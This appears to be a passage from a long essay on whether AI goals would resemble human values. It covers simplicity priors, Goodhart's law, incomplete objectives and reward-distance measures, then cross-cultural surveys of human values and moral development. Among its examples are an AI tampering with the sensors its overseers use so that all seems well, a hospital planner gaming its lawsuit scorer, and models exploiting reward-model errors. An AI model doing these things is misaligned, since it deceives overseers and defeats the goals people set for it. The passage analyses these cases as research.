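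The mathematician Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in 1964. If a computer is fed an endless series of coin flips as its program, the chance that the first flips spell out a particular program of *n* bits is 1 in 2 to the power of *n*, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. This weighting also avoids the problem that equal weights have with infinite sets. Yampolskiy's infinitely many minds with different favourite numbers would get less and less weight as their numbers took longer to write down, and the total would stay finite.

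However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that changing the underlying machine can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor. One language could have a single short instruction for everything humans care about, and another language could have one for counting sand. Giving simple minds more weight therefore means choosing a language instead of a measure.

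It is also unclear which values a preference for simplicity would favour. "Count the sand" looks much simpler than a description of everything a person cares about, but Carlsmith thinks this gives alien goals only a small advantage in a system that already knows a lot about people. Suppose a model with a trillion adjustable numbers uses 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up about a millionth of the whole, and the model needs it anyway to understand what people write. Caring about honesty may add only a connection between that existing concept and the model's motives.

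Researchers disagree about whether neural networks follow anything like Solomonoff's weighting. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who gave small networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. When complexity was measured with a standard compression program, frequency fell as complexity increased, roughly as Solomonoff's formula would suggest. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but doubts that it connects networks to a universal standard of simplicity. Every practical learning method suits some kinds of data and fails on others, and the useful task is to find out which.

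*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that the ordinary practice of keeping a network's weights small already favours functions that short programs can compute. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies a gap in such explanations. Older learning theory had a proof linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to success on new data, but the newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof.

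One can also skip simplicity and simply count settings of the weights. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, did this for small image-recognition networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1. They estimated how well a typical setting would do on new images if it got every training image right, and compared it with a network that had learned by *gradient descent*, the usual method of repeated small corrections. In their basic network for handwritten digits, the results were:

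| Training images | Typical setting that fits them | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. For the same networks and data, counting functions predicts failure on new images, while counting weight settings predicts fair success. How the network learns still matters, though the advantage from learning generally shrank as the training set grew. The largest network in the study had only about 152,000 weights, and none of the networks had goals, so the result is evidence about how badly a count can mislead, but not about what an AI would want.

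### Whether friendly goals are rare on any measure

The dispute resumed online in 2026, when one writer used Bertrand's chords to argue against the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly have deadly goals. A commenter replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because goals friendly to humans are rare under almost any measure not designed to favour them. The commenter's example was the definite, finite set of all possible weight settings for an enormous network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, the commenter argued, but only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly, and making friendly ones common would require adding a lot of very specific information.

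The writer answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could grow an animal at least as clever as a mouse would grow one with legs, yet evolution has readily produced clever animals with legs. The phrase "almost any measure" also assumes some way of weighting the measures, so the original problem arises again for the measures themselves.

The commenter is still right that a complicated and specific outcome doesn't become likely unless something makes it so. But this is also true of speaking English. Hardly any setting of a network's weights produces English sentences, and language models produce them because developers train them on English. That training is the kind of specific information the commenter had in mind. The rarity of friendly goals therefore shows that an AI won't acquire them by accident, but not whether human text gives a system human values or only knowledge of them.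 The commenter allowed for this in made-up figures, which began with a chance whose denominator had thousands of digits and ended, after both stages of training, at perhaps one half.

### How actual processes narrow the range

Natural selection can produce a mind only through a long series of small changes, each of which leaves a creature able to survive and breed. Carlsmith gives wheels as an example of something evolution seems to have trouble producing. It is much better at altering what already exists. Gyges notes that the proteins with which we see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting one from the other is far easier than making either from nothing. A mind that cared only about counting sand would leave no descendants, however many such minds are possible. But selection doesn't lead towards human values in particular, since it has also produced animals as different from us as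 crabs.

Selection also shapes what creatures want only as far as their surroundings test those wants. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small black dots will catch the same food, as long as the dots around them are flies. Belrose and Pope thought this didn't matter, because selection only needs to produce creatures that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A critic answered that fertility in South Korea had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Evolution gave people desires that used to lead to children, and in new surroundings many people satisfy those desires without having children.

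Training on human text narrows the range in a different way. A language model has to predict what people write, so it must represent what people want, fear and admire. Gyges argues that it would be harder to build a capable AI without giving it much information about human values, since one would have to leave out all of language. New models also resemble earlier ones. In the 20-choice example, this is a reason to think that training copies many of the choices. Gyges allows for exceptions, such as systems that learn only from pure mathematics, whose training data contains almost nothing about people.

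Human text contains cruelty as well as kindness, and much of it describes values the writer doesn't hold. Post-training selects among the characters the model could play, but only by what it rewards. For example, if every round gold object in training is a coin, a system that wants coins and one that wants round gold things will get the same score. Gyges finds it hard to see how things could suddenly go wrong so long as developers take small steps from systems they understand. But developers would need to know how large each step is, and Sloman's work on the space of minds suggests that a small change in a system's design can make a large difference to what it does.

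Direct design, in which people write a goal into the machine, narrows the range to goals that somebody can state precisely and has a reason to want. Nobody is likely to build a sand-counter on purpose. But the stated goal may leave out most of what the designer cares about, and a designer can write down a goal exactly and still not know what the machine will do. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second program picks the plan it scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate on anyone. They meant this as an argument against scheming, because the system exploits a flaw in the scoring program rather than making a cunning attempt to prevent lawsuits.

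## When a small difference in values matters

Two people can agree about every choice they ever face and still want different worlds. Suppose both want others to be happy, and both would cure a disease, feed the hungry and comfort a grieving friend. The first cares only about how people feel, while the second also cares whether their feelings are about anything real. These values rarely conflict in ordinary life, because people who feel loved usually are loved. But if someone built a machine that could give everybody a flawless illusion of a happy life, the first would want to plug in all of humanity and the second would regard this as a catastrophe.

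Yudkowsky generalized from cases like this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). His claim, the *fragility of value*, is that if a very powerful agent pursued a value system with a small error in it, most of what the original system valued would be lost. He thought only some errors would do this, but that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be enough.

Yudkowsky's first example is boredom. A mind that shared nearly everything humans value except their dislike of repetition might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without having done either. He also imagined the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he said he didn't know whether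 this was possible. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of things the future can't do without.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. A machine that wanted nothing but good dinners would try new restaurants for as long as the search was likely to be worthwhile, and would then order the same dish forever. People want some novelty even when they already know what they like best, and he thought this was a peculiarity of how we evolved.

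Not everyone finds these futures worthless. One reader of the essay didn't accept that a universe of endlessly repeated bliss would be a failure, and Carlsmith reports that several of his friends would be content with repetition or illusions. He therefore asks whether the argument also applies to differences between humans. Each example also removes a whole component of human values, but Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky sometimes made the broader claim that value falls off rapidly under many kinds of slight change. Supporting that claim requires explaining why slight changes would matter so much.

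### How two rankings come apart

The usual reason for thinking that a small difference in values matters comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this happens. In *regressional Goodhart*, the measure is imperfect. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get a good team, but not the best one. In *extremal Goodhart*, the search reaches cases outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated, where the relation between them is quite different. Carlsmith says this is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility.

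Choosing plans by an imperfect proxy for their value doesn't have to lead to disaster, even when the search is enormous. Suppose a machine picks the plan with the highest proxy score out of a million, where each score is the plan's true value plus an error. Let the scores and true values both be normally distributed (following a bell curve), with a correlation of 0.9. The highest of a million scores lies about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying that by the correlation gives the plan's expected true value, about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. The truly best plan would have a true value of about 4.9, so the machine loses only a tenth of what it could have had. If it searched a trillion plans, the winner would have a proxy score of about 7.1 and an expected true value of about 6.4.

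That result depends on the errors being normally distributed too, which makes very large ones extremely rare. The table below gives the winner's expected true value, in standard deviations above the average plan. Its last column keeps the correlation at 0.9 but gives the errors a *heavy tail*, so that large ones are uncommon but much less rare than under a normal distribution. The chance of an error larger than *x* then falls only in proportion to 1/*x*³.

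| Plans searched | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2.3 | about 1.6 |
| 1,000 | about 2.9 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.4 | about 0.1 |

Among a million plans, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically around 60 times the standard deviation of true value, while hardly any plan has a true value more than 5 standard deviations above average. The plan that scores highest on the proxy is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Because the errors are independent of the true values, that plan's true value is close to average. Anyone who tested this proxy on a hundred plans would think it worked fairly well.

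Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both results in general form. They consider options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and raise that threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of those options falls back to the average. If large errors become rare fast enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the tail also determines whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the real goal or harmful to it. Even falling back to the average can be harmful, because in a search over everything that could be done with the matter in a galaxy, an average arrangement contains no people.

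Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. They tested two *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training. They gave these models tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chatbot, and plotted the scores. Most of the plots looked roughly normal and one was ambiguous. A search for texts with extremely high scores also found none. This suggests the errors had light tails, but both models were small even by the standards of the time. Kwa and colleagues also think real errors probably depend on true value, whereas their reassuring theorem assumes the two are independent.

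A common safeguard in post-training is to penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if errors in the scores have heavy tails. The model could behave as before nearly all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer with an extremely high score. This could make its average score arbitrarily high while its average departure from the original behaviour shrank to almost nothing. The penalty would then be too small to prevent this, and the answers would be no better than before.

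### What happens to things the goal leaves out

Designers may leave something out of a goal because they can't measure it, so errors in a goal needn't be random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the harm from such omissions. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

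Their example is a program that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Human utility is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The program's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the program moves resources into revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, the highest possible, when all four are at 5. But the program's own score is still rising, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

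Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, everything the goal left out will be at its minimum. If any omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could trade some of it for more of something the goal includes. This alone doesn't make the outcome terrible, since in the example the minimum was only zero. Their main theorem is that for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the incomplete goal will push utility to that level or below if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

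The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The human always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute always uses up more of what is available.
- The robot's goal also increases with each attribute it mentions, and gives no weight at all to the others.
- The robot goes on optimising the same goal until it can do no better.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than whatever level of utility one has picked.

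The last of these is both necessary and sufficient for the result. It holds, for example, if every attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility than the last. This example assumes that utility and resource use can both be added up attribute by attribute, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero.

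The paper's referees at NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, thought the proofs were correct but disagreed about their importance. One wrote that the results relied heavily on the assumptions about steady increase, and that adding up utility attribute by attribute was an incredibly strong assumption. Another doubted that a single number could capture human preferences over such broad tasks. These are fair criticisms of the model as a prediction, but it does explain why leaving something out of a goal can do so much harm. The robot damages what its goal omits without aiming to, because it takes resources from there and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

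People can avoid the result by giving the robot new goals as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and always has a goal that includes the attributes that matter most at the time. A referee objected that people often don't know which attributes those are. The paper's other remedy is for the robot to keep everything its goal omits exactly as it is. The same referee pointed out that a robot following this rule would have to keep cutting back a growing tree if its goal didn't mention the tree's height.

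The theorem also doesn't cover goals that include every attribute but give some slightly the wrong weight. If the recommender's goal covers all four attributes but gives well-being only nine-tenths of its proper weight, the program will settle on a state with a utility of about 19.98 out of a possible 20. Even if the goal gives well-being half its proper weight, utility will be about 19.4. In this model, halving an attribute's weight lowers utility only slightly, but an attribute with no weight ends up at its minimum.

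### Measuring the distance between two goals

These cases suggest that an exact measure of how far apart two goals are would be useful. AI researchers have defined such distances for *reward functions*, which give a score to each step an agent takes. Comparing the scores directly would be misleading, because two reward functions can look different and still make the same behaviour best. For example, doubling every score doesn't change what the agent should do, and neither does giving a robot ten points for approaching a door, as long as it loses the same ten for going back.

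In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a measure of the distance between two reward functions. It first adjusts both functions to remove bonuses like the one the robot gets for approaching the door. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores on a sample of possible steps. The distance is the square root of (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 for reward functions that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling one function's scores doesn't change the distance, because correlation ignores scale.

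A correlation of 0.9 gives an EPIC distance of about 0.22. If choosing one of the million plans counts as a single step, the proxy and the true value are this far apart in both columns of the earlier table. The distance is the same whether the winning plan is nearly the best available or no better than average, because EPIC averages over the sampled steps, while an optimiser picks the exceptional ones.

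In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues tried to tie distance more closely to consequences with a family of measures called STARC (standardised reward comparison). These measures also remove differences that can't affect which behaviour is better, given how the particular environment works, then rescale both reward functions to a standard size and measure the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance limits how much an agent can lose under one reward function when it improves its behaviour under the other. This limit holds for every possible way of behaving, including the best, so it applies to powerful optimisers too.

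However, the limit also depends on a constant that varies with the environment. Some STARC distances hardly change when one plan in a million gets a very wrong score, but an optimiser may pick that plan. The constant has to be large enough to allow for this, so a small distance may guarantee little in a very large environment. The limit is also a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible results, and one per cent of that gap could still be large. Both EPIC and STARC assume that the two goals are defined over the same known set of situations, so they can't compare minds that divide the world up differently or whose goals change as they learn.

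### Whether learned values would have dangerous errors

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) doubts that the errors in an AI's values would be dangerous. People's values probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so human values are a region rather than a single point. One person might also end up in different parts of that region depending on how her reflection went. If an AI's values fell within the region, a future it shaped should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. The important question is therefore how close an AI's values need to be to human values, and Grace says nobody knows.

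Grace also thinks that Yudkowsky's examples only show what happens when a component of human values drops to zero, and give little evidence about smaller changes. By the same standard, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. But programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people still conclude that values are fragile even though machines now learn from examples. She makes an exception for schemers, since their real values could be almost anything.

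Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose two utility functions never differ by more than 1 point on any outcome. An AI that picks the best outcome by one of them, however powerful it is, can't lose more than 2 points by the other, because it can overrate its choice by at most 1 and underrate the alternative by at most 1.

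Jenner and Treutlein expect a different sort of error, in which the AI's values are almost right in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few others. Their main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything appears to be going well. If people reward whatever looks good to them, they will reward this too. More training examples won't help, because the ratings themselves are wrong. Jenner and Treutlein think differences between people are mostly harmless, since almost anyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

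Jenner and Treutlein also reject the comparison with faces. An image generator produces pictures like those it was trained on. Developers who want an AI to do better than any human has done have no such examples to copy. They might instead train a second program to score results, and then search for the result with the highest score. With faces, this would mean searching for the picture that the program scores as most face-like. Jenner and Treutlein say that with current systems this search doesn't produce a face. A program can therefore be good at recognizing faces and still give its highest score to a picture of something else.

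In the online debate over Grace's essay, one commenter objected that nobody makes faces that way. A generator asked for the picture at the centre of its range produces a normal face. Others replied that someone who wants an excellent essay isn't looking for the most typical one. This is a good reply if the AI searches very widely for whatever scores highest on its learned values, but an agent needn't do that. A woman who wants a close friend doesn't look for the object that would most strongly trigger her sense of friendliness, and she would probably avoid it if she heard of it. A mind that chose among fairly familiar plans in the same way could do well with imperfect values, much as the heavy-tailed proxy did fairly well with a hundred plans.

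People can also see at a glance whether a picture shows a face, so they can catch and correct an image generator's mistakes. They are much worse at judging whether a plan for the world would turn out well, and training may teach an AI to make the same mistakes in judgement.

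## What surveys across societies show about the spread of human values

Grace treated human values as a region rather than a single point, and surveys give some idea of how wide that region is. Many use a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) distinguishes ten types of value by the goals they express and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

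Quitting an office job to sail round the world satisfies wishes for excitement and independence but frustrates a wish for security. People who value excitement therefore tend to value independence too, and to care less than others about security. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) describes a model of values in which power and achievement, which serve oneself, lie opposite universalism and benevolence, which serve others. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour change, lie opposite tradition, conformity and security, which favour the status quo. Hedonism falls between stimulation and achievement.

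People can hold values from opposite sides of the circle at the same time. GESIS, a German social-science institute, reports a correlation of −0.20 between power and universalism but +0.28 between achievement and benevolence. Many doctors, for example, want both to excel and to help their patients. The circle also doesn't show how much anyone cares about each value, so a monk and a stockbroker could have opposite priorities and both fit it.

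In Schwartz's original questionnaire, people rate values such as "social justice" and "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In a later version, they read descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and say how similar they are to each. Some respondents give everything high ratings, so GESIS recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores show which values a person prioritizes, but they don't distinguish someone who cares passionately about everything from someone who cares only mildly.

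Researchers have found nearly the same circular arrangement of values in over 70 countries, though the model fits some countries better than others. Strack and Dobewall analysed 98 European samples and questioned an earlier conclusion that the fit is only "somewhat" worse in less developed societies. The poorer fit may be partly due to how abstract the original questionnaire is. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tested a questionnaire that uses short portraits of people instead. Their groups included 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, and they found a structure close to the one the model predicts.

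### A shared order of priorities

Average rankings of the ten values are also similar across societies, even though people could fit the same circle and rank the values in any order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. They adjusted each sample's ratings so that the overall average was about 4. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the last value, security, is next to the first, power.

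| Value | What it is about | Adults, 13 nations | Students, 54 nations | US students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.67 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3.73 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 4.58 | 4.37 |
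| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | 2.85 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others | 4.19 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 3.99 | 3.86 |

Benevolence ranked first and power last among adults, teachers and students alike. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's scores on the ten values with the average scores of the other nations. For the adults, these correlations ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans and averaged 0.92. The averages for teachers and students were almost as high.

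The main exception was black Africa, where respondents in every sample gave conformity the most importance and self-direction unusually little. Students in Fiji had similar priorities. Ugandan students' priorities had a correlation of only 0.57 with those of other nations, and Fijian students' only 0.62. Some of this difference may be due to bad data, since the answers in six samples, including some from Uganda and Fiji, didn't clearly separate several of the ten values. But Schwartz and Bardi thought the difference was real, and suggested that large households with little privacy need strict rules, which makes conformity more useful and independence more disruptive.

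Schwartz and Bardi suggested that the usual order of values arises because groups need their members to cooperate, to work productively and to get some of what they want for themselves, in that order of importance. They offered this only as a plausible explanation. If they are right, much of the agreement across societies comes from people living in similar conditions, which fits Sloman's view that a mind's niche helps determine its motives. A mind that didn't depend on a group would have less reason to put benevolence first.

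The scores of the American students in the table have a correlation of 0.89 with those of students elsewhere. The Americans rated universalism less than half a point below the norm on a nine-point scale, but national averages for students vary so little that this gap is about 1.7 standard deviations. Schwartz and Bardi concluded that these students care much less about strangers than is typical.

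National averages can also agree while individuals disagree. If half the people in every country put power first and the other half put benevolence first, every country would have the same average ranking. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) also examined how far people within a country share values. Its largest data set covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity behaved roughly as one would expect of a value that a whole culture shares.

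### How far two populations overlap

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) measures how much populations overlap, rather than comparing only their averages. Suppose that people in two countries rate the importance of tradition, and that the ratings in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the averages are 4.0 and 4.5, the curves cross halfway between them, at 4.25. About 40% of people in the more traditional country fall below that point, and about 40% of people in the other country fall above it. Together, these two parts make up the area shared by the curves, so the overlap is about 80%.

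Psychologists usually call a gap of half a standard deviation medium. If two countries differed by that much in how traditional their people are on average, a survey of a few thousand people would easily detect it. But a random person from the more traditional country would be more traditional than a random person from the other only about 64% of the time.

How researchers graph their results affects how similar two groups seem. Hanel and colleagues showed people data from two groups that overlapped by 80%. People who saw the data as overlapping curves estimated the groups' similarity at 78% on average, while those who saw a bar chart of the averages estimated it at 65%.

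Hanel and colleagues analysed the answers of 86,272 people in 60 countries to the World Values Survey, on 22 subjects that included Schwartz's ten values. The answers overlapped by an average of 84% between two countries, 96% between two income groups and 97% between men and women. Countries differed most over personal and sexual matters such as abortion and homosexuality. The average answer on these matters was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The lowest overlap between two countries on this subject was 6%.

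Earlier studies that Hanel and colleagues cite found that the variance in values and personality traits is 9 to 15 times as large within countries as between them. If the ratio is ten, the total variance is 1.1 times the variance within countries. Two people from different countries are then typically only about 5% further apart than two people from the same country, because the square root of 1.1 is about 1.05. So one country contains nearly the full range found across all countries on most values, though sexual morality is a clear exception.

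These figures probably make populations look more alike than they are. The survey measured each of Schwartz's values with a single question, and careless or confused answers increase the spread of scores within each country. If half the variance within each country in the tradition example were error, the true overlap would be about 72% instead of 80%.

Small differences on separate values also add up. The average gap between two countries was 0.39 standard deviations, an overlap of about 84%. If two countries differed by that much on each of ten unrelated values, their overlap on all ten together would be only about 54%. Schwartz's values are related, so the real figure would differ, but two populations are easier to tell apart by their whole set of priorities than by any single one.

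### Cooperation in 60 societies

Most people who answer international surveys can read, and they may know more than their neighbours do about other cultures. Hanel and colleagues mention research in which small societies, such as foragers in Tanzania and hunters in Siberia, differed more than students in different countries do. Anthropologists' written accounts cover more of these societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used such accounts to study moral views of seven behaviours in 60 societies:

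- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting prior possession

Curry and colleagues predicted that every culture would regard seven cooperative behaviours as good, because each solves a problem of cooperation that people face everywhere. They found that moral views of the seven were uniformly favourable. Most of these views appeared in most of the societies studied, and they appeared equally often in every region of the world.

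The seven categories are so broad that societies can approve of the same one and still disagree about what is right. Reciprocity, for example, includes revenge, so a society that honours blood feuds and one that treats them as murder can both approve of it. In earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 out of 80 societies prescribe revenge, and 90 out of 168 consider vengeance by a kin group legitimate. Curry therefore went further than the evidence when he concluded in ProSocial World (2018) that everyone agrees that promoting the common good is right.

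The seven behaviours can also conflict, as when a woman must decide whether to hide her brother from the police. Curry and colleagues expect people to condemn a form of cooperation only when it comes at the expense of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Two societies could approve of all seven behaviours and still disagree about which loyalty is larger. An account of a society's values may also leave out members who disagree with them.

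### Countries moving apart

Researchers have also used the World Values Survey to study whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They compared answers to 40 questions from about 406,000 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once between 1981 and 2022. *World Value Drift* notes that the results show national values diverging overall. Among the sharpest divergences were those over whether homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable and how important it is for children to be obedient.

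The standard deviation of national averages on homosexuality grew by 141%. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Rich Western countries account for much of the divergence, because they became more permissive while averages in Asia and Africa changed little, though countries in the same region grew more alike. Most of the widening had happened by the survey's fifth round, and the eighth, which runs from 2024 to 2026, could show whether it has resumed.

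Disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others, with no general trend. Each survey round had different respondents, so the results can't show whether individuals changed their minds.

*World Value Drift* reports that a single factor, mostly concerning the individual's freedom from the group, accounted for 65% of the variation between countries. A country's score on that factor therefore predicts its answers to many of the survey questions fairly well.

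Many of the questions that divided countries most were about the morality of particular acts, such as divorce, and people who share the same values can still disagree about these. Countries can therefore differ on such questions and still share the stable order of priorities that Schwartz and Bardi described. Disagreement about the importance of obedience looks more like a difference in values, and obedience is close to conformity, the value that stood out in Fischer and Schwartz's data.

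### What the questions leave out

These studies surveyed only humans, so they can show how widely human values vary but not how much of mind-design space those values occupy. They also record what people care about now, and long reflection might bring people's values closer together or drive them further apart.

The survey questions are based on human life. Schwartz derived his ten types of values from biological needs, the demands of dealing with other people and the survival of groups. To check whether the list was complete, researchers in 18 countries added as many as six values they thought were missing, but all the additions fitted the existing types. The European Social Survey (2023) therefore describes the ten as probably covering the major differences that cultures recognise. This is good evidence that the list covers what humans care about, but a mind without a body, a family or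 a group might care about something that nobody in those 18 countries would have thought to add.

People who give the same answers on a questionnaire may also have different goals. Nearly everyone wants health and money, because these help with raising children, writing symphonies and waging war. Schwartz and Bardi avoided part of this problem by leaving "healthy" out of their scores, because its meaning varied between cultures, and by counting wealth towards power, which people rated lowest. But they kept "capable" and "freedom", which are useful for almost any purpose. The questionnaire has no item about sand, so if Bostrom's sand-counting machine rated each item by how much it wanted that thing, it might rate both of these highly and look like an independent-minded person.

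## What happens when the same people are asked again

A country's average can shift between rounds of the World Values Survey even if nobody changes their mind, because old people die and young people take their place. To find out whether individuals change, researchers need a *panel*, a group of people they question repeatedly over years or decades. A panel can also show whether people who start with similar values come to differ.

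### From childhood to adulthood

Children as young as five can tell different values apart, and their priorities then change direction more than once. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) brings together several panels that followed children. In middle childhood, caring for others and trying new things become more important, and status and conformity become less important. In early adolescence, success and status gain importance again. One panel followed 107 young adults for eight years from age 21 or 22. They came to care more about other people, security, tradition and power, but less about achievement.

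The younger children are, the faster their values change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which children's values shifted within periods of a few months to two years. Small children mostly adopt their family's priorities and form their own as they become more independent.

Conflict among a child's values may be one cause of change. *Value incoherence precedes value change* tests this idea on thirteen groups of children and adolescents from several cultures. In Schwartz's model, equality and power over others conflict, so a boy who ranks both at the top should be more likely to change than a boy whose values fit together. The study found that incoherence did precede change. But a boy who ticks answers at random will also look incoherent, and his answers will be different next time whether or not he had any conflict to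 resolve. The finding supports the theory only to the extent that careless answers don't explain it.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that children's thinking about right and wrong changes between about 10 and 12. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg suspected that it keeps developing after that. *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) recounts that Kohlberg interviewed a core group of 72 boys about moral dilemmas and described six stages of moral reasoning. His best-known dilemma asks whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife.

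Kohlberg scored the boys on the reasons they gave, whatever their verdict. A boy at Stage 1 might say that the man shouldn't steal because he would go to prison, and a boy at Stage 2 that he should if he wants his wife's company. A boy at Stage 3 might say that a good husband would steal, and one at Stage 4 that society would fall apart if people ignored the law. Someone at Stage 5 might say that laws exist to protect people's rights and that life comes before property. Someone at Stage 6 appeals to principles of justice that apply to every human being.

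Anne Colby and colleagues followed Kohlberg's participants for 20 years and published the results in 1983. A textbook graph of their data, Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, shows reasoning at Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 reasoning rose and then fell, while Stage 4 kept rising into young adulthood. Stage 5 increased with age but remained rare.

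All these participants were male. Carol Gilligan and others called the theory sexist, and other critics thought it culturally biased. *The Moral Development of the Child* reports that John Snarey reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries and concluded that the stages up to about the fourth could count as universal. The higher stages are more doubtful. Kohlberg took much of Stage 6 from the philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, who made impartial justice central to morality. A woman who, after careful thought, puts loyalty to her family above impartial justice may therefore score lower than Rawls would, although her values differ from his and she may be no less mature.

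The order of the stages is also in some doubt. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein gave 234 people in three age groups the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire built on Kohlberg's stages. They could not replicate the results of an earlier study that had used the same procedure with a less representative group of adults, and they found no clear evidence that the stages come in a particular order. Since they compared people of different ages and used a different test, their findings count more against the questionnaire than against Colby's follow-up. But Kohlberg's interview has problems too. When Rubin and Trotter gave it to the same people twice in 1977, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.44.

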